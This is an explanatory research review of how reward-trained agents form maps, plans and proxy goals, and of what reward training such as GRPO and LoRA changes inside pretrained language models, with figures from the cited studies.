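*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to walk through virtual copies of real buildings without seeing them. At each step, an agent receives the position of its goal, its own position and heading relative to where it started, its previous action, and a signal that it is close to the goal. It can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees or stop. The only sign of a wall is that a forward move covers less ground than usual. The policy is an LSTM, a standard network whose memory is a list of numbers carried from one step to the next, and nothing in its design resembles a map.

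The reward is much denser than a win or a loss. An agent earns 2.5 for stopping within 0.2 metres of the goal. For every other step, it receives

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1} - 0.001$$

where $d_t$ is the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal. The simulator calculates this path from its own map, so the reward contains information about walls that the agent's sensors lack. If the only door is behind the agent, walking straight towards the goal earns a negative reward. Apart from discounting, the rewards for progress add up to the total distance covered along the shortest path, so the critic has to estimate how far the agent still has to walk around the walls. That gives the network a fairly direct reason to represent the layout. But the reward is not an input, and the test buildings were new, so the agent had to work out each layout from its own movements.

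After about 2 billion steps of training in 483 buildings, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of test episodes. Their routes were 62.9% as efficient as the shortest path, counting failures as zero. A simple wall-following algorithm always reached the goal, but its routes were only 46% as efficient as the shortest path, even with an oracle choosing which way it turned at each wall.

This success depends on memory, since agents without it almost never arrived. Wijmans and colleagues also tested agents that could remember only a limited number of recent steps. Performance improved as they raised the limit, until it reached about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

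To test what the memory contains, the researchers copied it at the end of a journey into a second agent trained to start with such a memory. They then sent the second agent from the same start to the same goal. Its efficiency was 85.0%, 22 points higher than the first agent's. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network that had followed the same route, scored about 13 points lower, so most of the improvement came from the memory. The second agent cut out detours and sometimes crossed floor that the first had never walked on. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start.

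Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's route, using only its memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained network. When an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The decoder must have learned some of this from the other buildings it was trained on.

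The evidence for a map is good but incomplete by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. The untrained network controls for what the decoder can do alone, and an action and a value estimate couldn't contain a floor plan. But the decoder has many layers, so it isn't a simple probe. A stricter control would give the decoder the raw list of the agent's positions, since a route already shows where some of the floor is. The transplant shows that another agent can learn to use the memory. Showing that the original agent navigates by a map would require erasing a wall from its memory and checking whether it then tried to walk through that wall.

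A linear probe also predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last move had caused a collision, and with 96% accuracy using only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers. This is less surprising than the map, because one can infer a collision from the last action and two successive positions.

The map seems to depend on the agent being blind and on training in a variety of buildings. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the decoding on an agent with a depth camera. Its trained memory had slightly lower overlap than an untrained one (40.1% against 42.9%), but scored higher on a measure that gives floor and obstacles equal weight (61.8% against 53.1%). An agent with a camera has less need to remember walls because it can see them. Other blind agents, trained in a single building with fixed coordinates, learned almost perfect routes through it but failed every journey in a new building, despite having the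 same network and reward as before.

Even the successful agents kept only part of what they had experienced. Their memories were less accurate about detours than about the rest of the route. About 62% of the journeys the researchers checked by hand included a detour, and the average detour took 101 steps.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained actor-critic agents on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The agents earned 10 points for completing a level, but they were also rewarded for partial progress, earning 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and losing 1 for pushing one off. They lost 0.01 points with every step.

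The best network was the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), whose memory is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. The network updates a square's numbers mainly from that square and its neighbours, using the same weights for every square, and runs through its layers three times before each move.

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
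|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network for images | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler network for images | 25% | 92% |
| LSTM whose memory isn't laid out like the board | 5% | 74% |

The DRC's grid-shaped memory clearly helps, especially early in training. It suits Sokoban, where what happens on a square depends on the squares beside it. But the DRC has no planning algorithm built in, and two networks that were designed to imitate planning algorithms solved only 56% and 57% of levels.

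Guez and colleagues found signs of planning in the DRC's behaviour. When they made trained agents wait for up to ten steps before their first move, the agents solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. An LSTM without the grid layout didn't benefit from waiting. DRC agents trained on levels with four boxes also lost little accuracy on levels with up to seven.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. For each square, they used linear probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it did so before the episode ended, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The probes were given only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, and they far outperformed probes given the same square of the raw board. Together, the predictions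 usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

They then edited the agent's plans in levels they had built with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the direction that the probe associates with "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for entering the long route to the activations at its start. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

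| Edited layer | Agent's own route | Same edit with random directions | Route of a box | Same edit with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Results with random directions varied widely between attempts, but edits based on probes were consistently more effective. This evidence satisfies all three conditions: the raw board doesn't contain the plan in a simple form, the output shows only the next move, and changing the plan changes what the agent does.

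The plans also improved while the agent waited. When it had to stand still for five steps, the probes became better at predicting its later moves. During training, the probes could first read the plans at around the time the agent began to benefit from waiting. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had earlier found that this benefit appeared within 70 million training steps, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones.

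Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a DRC makes its plans. The network has 96 channels, each storing one number per square, and 59 of them, the path channels, record where boxes or the agent will go. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step caused a 57.6% drop in the solve rate. Doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a 10.5% drop, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

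The researchers also controlled the agent more reliably by editing these channels than by making edits based on probes. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements produced the intended move in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for probe-based edits. For box movements, the figures were 86% and 83%. The researchers concluded that the probes had given weight to some channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore exaggerate how widely a network spreads the information it acts on.

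The weights between the path channels contain some of the rules of the game. If the channel for pushing right is active on one square, the weights activate it on the next square to the right, where the push would move the box. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along a blocked path and erase it so another can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a transition model, and they found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 board.

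The architecture gave the agent a memory cell for every square, the same rule across the whole board, and repeated updates. The agent had to learn from reward that boxes move when pushed, that walls stop them, and that paths should join boxes to targets. A less suitable network might learn something similar, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet too. But they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

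The agent also doesn't record the length of a route in its path channels, though a person would probably use that length because longer routes earn less reward. The agent still tends to take short routes because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and the first complete path suppresses the others.

### Coins, cheese and corners

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built cases where an agent could earn full reward without learning what the reward was for. In CoinRun, a video game, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of reward. The levels varied widely during training, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the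 coin.

A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and found that it collected a randomly placed coin in 59.1% of them. A policy that just moved and jumped to the right at random bumped into the coin in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage might come entirely from dying less often.

More training of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Suppose the designers had given the 10 points for reaching the right-hand wall instead of the coin. If the agent can never reach the wall without the coin during training, every episode brings the same reward under either rule, and so every update is the same. Two agents trained under different rules but with the same starting weights and random seed would end up as identical networks. The reward carries zero bits about which rule the designers had in mind, so the outcome depends on which behavior is easiest for the network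 to learn with that training algorithm. Moving right is easy to learn because it works from anywhere in the level.

Colour and shape can compete in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, so the reward was consistent with seeking either yellow objects or lines. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

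Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the CoinRun experiment, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. But a reward that separates two features only slightly may not be enough. In another maze, the agent had to reach a piece of cheese near the top right-hand corner. It kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region, probably because heading for the corner covered most of the route.

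These experiments measure behavior, so they can't show whether the network represents the object the agent ignores. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the maze agents, which had trained with the cheese in the top right 5-by-5 block. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere. After reaching the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, the agent went on to reach the cheese in about 71% of cases, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was close by.

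About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the agent's preferred move at the decision point in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a chosen location. This is a small example of the retargeting that Wentworth hopes to use for alignment, though it sometimes failed and was less effective than moving the cheese.

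The maze agent therefore represented the cheese even though it often walked past it. During training, the agent had to find the cheese within the small block where it was placed. A convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole image, so a detector learned in one corner also works in the others. The cheese channels causally affect the agent's behavior, but a simple filter could probably find the cheese in the raw image, so the channels may not count as a learned model in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. The CoinRun agents may also represent the coin without acting on it.

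### Comparing one agent with another

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 compare the representations of different reward-trained agents. In the most direct comparison, *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained a DQN agent and a PPO agent to find a goal in a maze with six successive left-or-right choices. Both networks had the same layers up to the output, received the same pictures and solved the maze.

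The researchers measured the cosine similarity of the activations for every pair of positions in the maze, which is 1 when the activations point in the same direction. They averaged it over pairs that call for the same action, and over pairs that are equivalent once the actions are relabelled, such as positions in mirrored branches. They compared these averages with the average over all pairs and with the same measurements before training. Similarity in DQN was high for the equivalent pairs and low for the same-action pairs, while PPO showed the reverse.

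The counting world has a similar symmetry. An image of three objects is equivalent to one of five if "add" and "remove" are swapped. If the result carried over, a DQN agent would tend to encode three more like five, and a PPO agent more like zero, one and two. The first grouping is roughly by value and the second roughly by best action, which fits what each algorithm has to learn.

DQN and PPO also collect their data differently. To separate this effect from that of the objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent in a smaller maze using a version of SARSA, a value-learning method that collects data as PPO does. Its representation resembled DQN's, so the objective is the more likely cause. They found the same pattern in two other environments, but it was weaker, particularly in the video game Pong. They used only cosine similarity, and they compared which positions each network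 represents similarly rather than calculating a similarity score between the networks. The result is still evidence against the idea that reward alone determines a representation, because two agents with the same reward, inputs and layers, and equally good behaviour, represented the same maze differently.

Comparisons among predictive models are easier to find. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained predictors on top of several frozen image encoders in five simulated environments. They measured how often two predictors placed the same situations close together. Predictors that used transformer encoders became more alike during training, and the researchers checked that this similarity wasn't just inherited from the encoders. A predictor that used a ResNet encoder remained different, but it was also much worse at planning, succeeding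 26% of the time on a pushing task where the others succeeded 68% to 90% of the time. It is therefore a weak counterexample, since the hypothesis is about capable models.

None of these predictors learned from reward. The networks in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) also learned without reward, on different geometric tasks about the same cities. *PRISM* (2026) measures the effect of reward training, but in language models already trained on text. A direct test of convergence would compare an agent trained from scratch on reward with a predictor of the same environment. Stooke and colleagues came closest to this by comparing two encoders on a single scene from Breakout.

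### Why some agents learned maps and plans

Hidden information helps to explain why the blind agents formed maps, but not why Sokoban agents form plans. The blind agents had to remember walls because they couldn't see them. A Sokoban agent can see the whole board, so it doesn't need memory to know where anything is. Memory helps it because working out a solution takes more computation than the network can do in one step, and without memory the agent would have to start again before every move.

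Varied training also matters, but only some kinds of variety help. Blind agents trained in a single building memorized it, while those trained in hundreds learned to explore. Both groups also received a new goal in every episode, which makes them somewhat like the agents in the theorems about many goals. CoinRun's training levels varied widely too, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

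Whether dense reward is necessary is harder to assess. The blind agents received a reward for progress at every step and the Sokoban agents received one for each box, so neither case shows that a single number at the end of an episode would have been enough. The maze agent got its reward for reaching the cheese and still learned to track it, but an object's location is much simpler to represent than a floor plan. A denser reward could have helped the CoinRun agent learn faster, but it wouldn't have taught the agent to seek the coin rather than move right. The coin was always at the right end of the training levels, so the agent would have earned points for getting closer to it just by moving right.

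All the variables that researchers found in these agents affect the reward. Knowing about walls, pushes and cheese is useful for many purposes, so an agent that represents them has something more general than a list of habits. But none of these studies tested whether an agent represents a persistent, visible feature that never affects its reward, such as colour in the counting world. Detours faded from the blind agents' memories, which suggests that a reward learner with limited memory might drop such a feature.

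The published cases are also not a random sample. Bush and colleagues chose the DRC because it already behaved as though it could plan. Researchers look for variables they can name, in games where the right answer is easy to check. Null results are harder to publish, and harder to interpret because probes can miss things. Langosco and colleagues made shortcuts more likely by designing levels in which a misleading one always worked. These studies therefore cannot show how often reward training produces a map, a plan or a shortcut in an environment that researchers did not choose with that result in mind.

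## What reward training changes in pretrained language models

Developers usually train language models on reward with a model-free method such as GRPO. Unlike agents that solve Sokoban levels or walk through buildings, a language model starts this training with whatever abstractions it formed by predicting text. Experiments on language models therefore show what reward training adds to these abstractions, and which of them it preserves or weakens.

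Experiments on pretrained language models can't show what reward training would teach a network that starts from random weights, because reward training would fail without pretraining on text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a network would write any particular three-token answer about once in $10^{15}$ attempts, so in practice it would never earn a reward to learn from.

Most of the experiments use mathematics or programming problems, where a program checks the answer and returns 1 or 0. Researchers usually compare reward training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token.

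### How small an update is enough

Thinking Machines tested how much capacity reward training needs, using a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction, called an adapter:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant, and the adapter's rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192 and can shift the matrix's output in only one direction.

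The researchers compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, trying a range of learning rates for each. For reward training, they used Llama-3.1-8B on two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder MATH, and Qwen3-8B-Base on a larger dataset, DeepMath. They chose Llama for the first two because Qwen's pretraining data had already improved its mathematics, which would make the effect of reward training harder to see.

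With reward training, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. On DeepMath, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning had almost identical learning curves, and models trained either way learned to backtrack and check their own work. But in supervised training on large datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

This is expected if reward carries few bits. The rewards in the MATH run could provide at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters and could store nearly 20 times as many bits, at about 2 bits per parameter, an estimate the article takes from earlier work. But a small adapter would also be enough if the reward carried many bits and the model already knew almost everything it needed. Adapters of sufficient rank also matched full fine-tuning in supervised training on small and medium datasets, where each example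 carries far more bits than a pass/fail reward.

The 13-parameter experiment by Morris and colleagues is evidence for both explanations. Training 13 parameters with reward brought the model to 91% on GSM8K, but supervised fine-tuning of the same parameters brought it to only 83%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Both methods started from the same model, so stored knowledge alone can't explain the difference.

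However, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get most of the benefit. The number of bits in a verdict doesn't depend on the size of the model, so this trend fits better with the idea that larger models already know more. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may already be in the weights and that training only has to change the style, for example by making answers longer. The untrained model scored 76% in this experiment but 88% in another evaluation they report, so several points of the improvement may have come just from learning how to present answers.

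Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters closed about two thirds of the gap between the untrained model and full fine-tuning, and training 196 closed 87%. For a version of Qwen that specialises in mathematics, training 196 parameters closed only 29%. Llama needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen to perform equally well, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

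Too much capacity may also be harmful. *Structure Over Scale* reports that, with GRPO and moderate batch sizes, raising the rank past a threshold made training fail suddenly and irrecoverably. This result conflicts with the finding that all ranks perform alike, but it is consistent with the success of rank 1.

### How many weights change

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most of a language model's weights unchanged, even when full fine-tuning allows all of them to change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared published models before and after training in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025). Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15%. When they repeated the reinforcement learning and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same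 model.

Few weights visibly change at each step of reward training, mostly because of rounding rather than because the reward signal carries few bits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights have a nonzero gradient at each step. But models usually run in bfloat16, a number format that rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.02, the smallest visible change is about 0.00008. A typical step in reward training moves it by about 0.000003, so a visible change would take about 26 steps in the same direction. Training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which these small steps add up.

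In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a measure designed for bfloat16 and found that reward training left 36% to 92% of all weights unchanged. Most of this apparent sparsity vanished when they raised the learning rate, so the number of unchanged weights is poor evidence of how much information the reward carried.

Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network, more than the reward, determines where reward training changes the weights. They compared five models that started from the same weights but were trained on different data with different algorithms. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights had an overlap of about 0.58, compared with about 0.44 by chance. Reward training also mostly avoided each matrix's principal directions, the ones along which it amplifies its input most, whereas supervised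 fine-tuning altered them. When the researchers rotated the weights without changing the model's behaviour, the overlap between runs disappeared.

*Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that reward training changed different models' weights in unrelated directions. This is compatible with the earlier result, because one run can raise a weight that another lowers.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had nearly full rank. A sparse update can have full rank. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with one nonzero entry in each row and column is 99.9% zeros and has rank 1,000. The finding is compatible with the success of rank-1 adapters, because it describes what training does when nothing restricts it, while the adapters show that updates of much lower rank would have been enough.

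### New abilities or better odds

Reward might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or make it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Average scores can't distinguish these effects, so *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

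Suppose the base model (the model before reward training) solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Reward training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, so the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 (the share of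 problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell.

The base models also seem to have been able to produce the trained models' solutions already. On one competition, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. For two of the problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about as much probability as its own likelier solutions, though two problems is a very small sample. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions did better than its base model at every $k$, so training can enable a model of this size to solve more problems.

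The main objection is that pass@k counts lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and found that reward training then helped at every $k$. Yue and colleagues had checked for luck by reading each model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. They found the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Lucky answers may therefore explain some of the mathematics results, but they don't explain the programming ones.

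Reward training might stay within the base model's abilities because a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems that most need new reasoning, and argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model's abilities. So the limit may come from the choice of problems rather than from reward. Yue and colleagues leave open whether models trained for much longer would overtake their base models.

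Making each step of a long solution more reliable can let a model solve problems it almost never solved before. If a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will complete the solution about 6 times in a million attempts. Raising each step to 95% raises the success rate for the whole solution to 60%. Measured by pass@256, the model has gained a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time. A newly solved problem is therefore weak evidence that reward has created a new abstraction, since the model may only have learned to combine its existing ones reliably.

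### Features and old skills

Comparing the models' internals is a more direct approach. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data, one with reward and one by supervised fine-tuning. They also found similar patterns in a Llama model.

They compared the copies using a crosscoder, a network that translates the activations of several models into one shared list of features. For any given input, most of the features are zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model's activations from the list, giving every feature a separate output vector $d$ for each model. The share

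$$\frac{\|d_{\text{tuned}}\|}{\|d_{\text{base}}\|+\|d_{\text{tuned}}\|}$$

is near 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally, near 1 for one found only in the tuned model, and near 0 for one that the tuned model has lost.

Most features were near 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8 and lost a fair number of old ones, while reward training produced few at either extreme. On this measure, reward training mostly reused abstractions the model already had. However, the crosscoder may miss some of what matters in a network, and a shared feature can take on a different role.

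The scores for Qwen3-4B show how far the effects of mathematics training spread:

| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% |
| Supervised | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| Reward | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% |

CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so the base model did no better than guessing. Training on mathematics can't have taught it many everyday facts, so reward probably helped it use facts it already had. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on the same test before further training, 76.1% after reward training, and 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning.

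Shi and colleagues then looked for features that were more active in the reward-trained model on questions that only it answered correctly. They found 50 such features in one model and 16 in the other that appeared in all five of their general tests. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of those questions. Turning them up in the base models made those models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly.

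The researchers conclude that the base models had the knowledge but did not normally activate it. The larger effects support this, but the design exaggerates the smaller ones because the sample contained only questions the base model had failed. Any disturbance could only raise its score, and random guessing among four options would get about a quarter of the questions right.

Reward training also damages old skills less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, the reward-trained models kept more of their other abilities.

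The best predictor of forgetting was how much training changed the model's output probabilities on the new task, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new models. It predicted forgetting very well in a small image network ($R^2 = 0.96$) and fairly well in language models ($R^2 = 0.71$).

The image task shows why reward tends to keep this divergence small. The network sees a digit and may name any digit of the same parity. Suppose for some even digit it answers "4" 40% of the time, "2" 10% of the time, and an odd number otherwise. The closest fully correct policy keeps the old proportions, answering "4" 80% of the time and "2" 20%. Reward training tends towards such a policy because it reinforces correct answers that the network already gives. Supervised training with "2" as the only label for that digit would force a much larger change.

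Supervised learning can also preserve old skills if it copies suitable examples. For the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct policy closest to the original one and trained a network to copy it. That network forgot even less than the reward-trained one. Copying the outputs of a reward-trained model also preserved old skills as well as reward training did. How well a model keeps its inherited abilities therefore depends on how close its new behaviour is to the old.

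### Rewarding an agent for predicting

In all these experiments, the reward depended on answers or task success. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) used reward to train prediction. A language model acts in an environment and records what happens. It then receives the history and an action, reasons in words, and describes the next state. An embedding model converts this description and the actual next state into lists of numbers. The reward is 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise. GRPO trains the model on these rewards, then on task success in a second stage.

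The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks through text commands, and Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench, where an agent handles customer service using software tools. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Supervised copying of the next state | 2.8% | 27.9% |
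| Reward for predicting the next state | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Reward for task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Supervised copying, then task reward | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| Prediction reward, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Adding the prediction stage raised success by 6.9 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ²-Bench compared with task reward alone. The format-only control used the same data and amount of training as the prediction stage, so extra training and better formatting don't explain the gains from that stage alone. Some of the new knowledge was basic. On τ²-Bench, for example, the share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

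GRPO is a model-free algorithm, but after the first stage the agent is no longer model-free in the sense used so far, because it has been trained to predict its observations. Each verdict still carries at most one bit, but that bit now concerns how the environment responds to an action, so training directly rewards the agent for learning the dynamics, even where they don't affect its task. Whether reinforcement learning teaches an agent about the world therefore depends on what the reward measures.

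The training method still affects the result. Supervised training to copy the same next states rewarded exact wording and didn't allow for reasoning, and it made the agents worse until they trained on task success. It also caused more forgetting. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a general-knowledge test fell by 10.1 points, compared with 2.4 points with the prediction reward.

The choice of examples also affected success. About 43% of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's actions in ALFWorld were invalid, so much of its experience consisted of failed commands. The researchers normally removed most of the examples that were easy to predict. When they kept them all, success on ALFWorld fell to 2.9%. This drop did not occur when they collected the data with scripted actions that were always valid.

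The gains also depended on the base model. On τ²-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B had difficulty using its better predictions to make better decisions, while stronger base models improved substantially. The embedding model that scored the predictions had also been trained on text, so earlier training on text supplied both the agent's starting abilities and the standard for a correct prediction.
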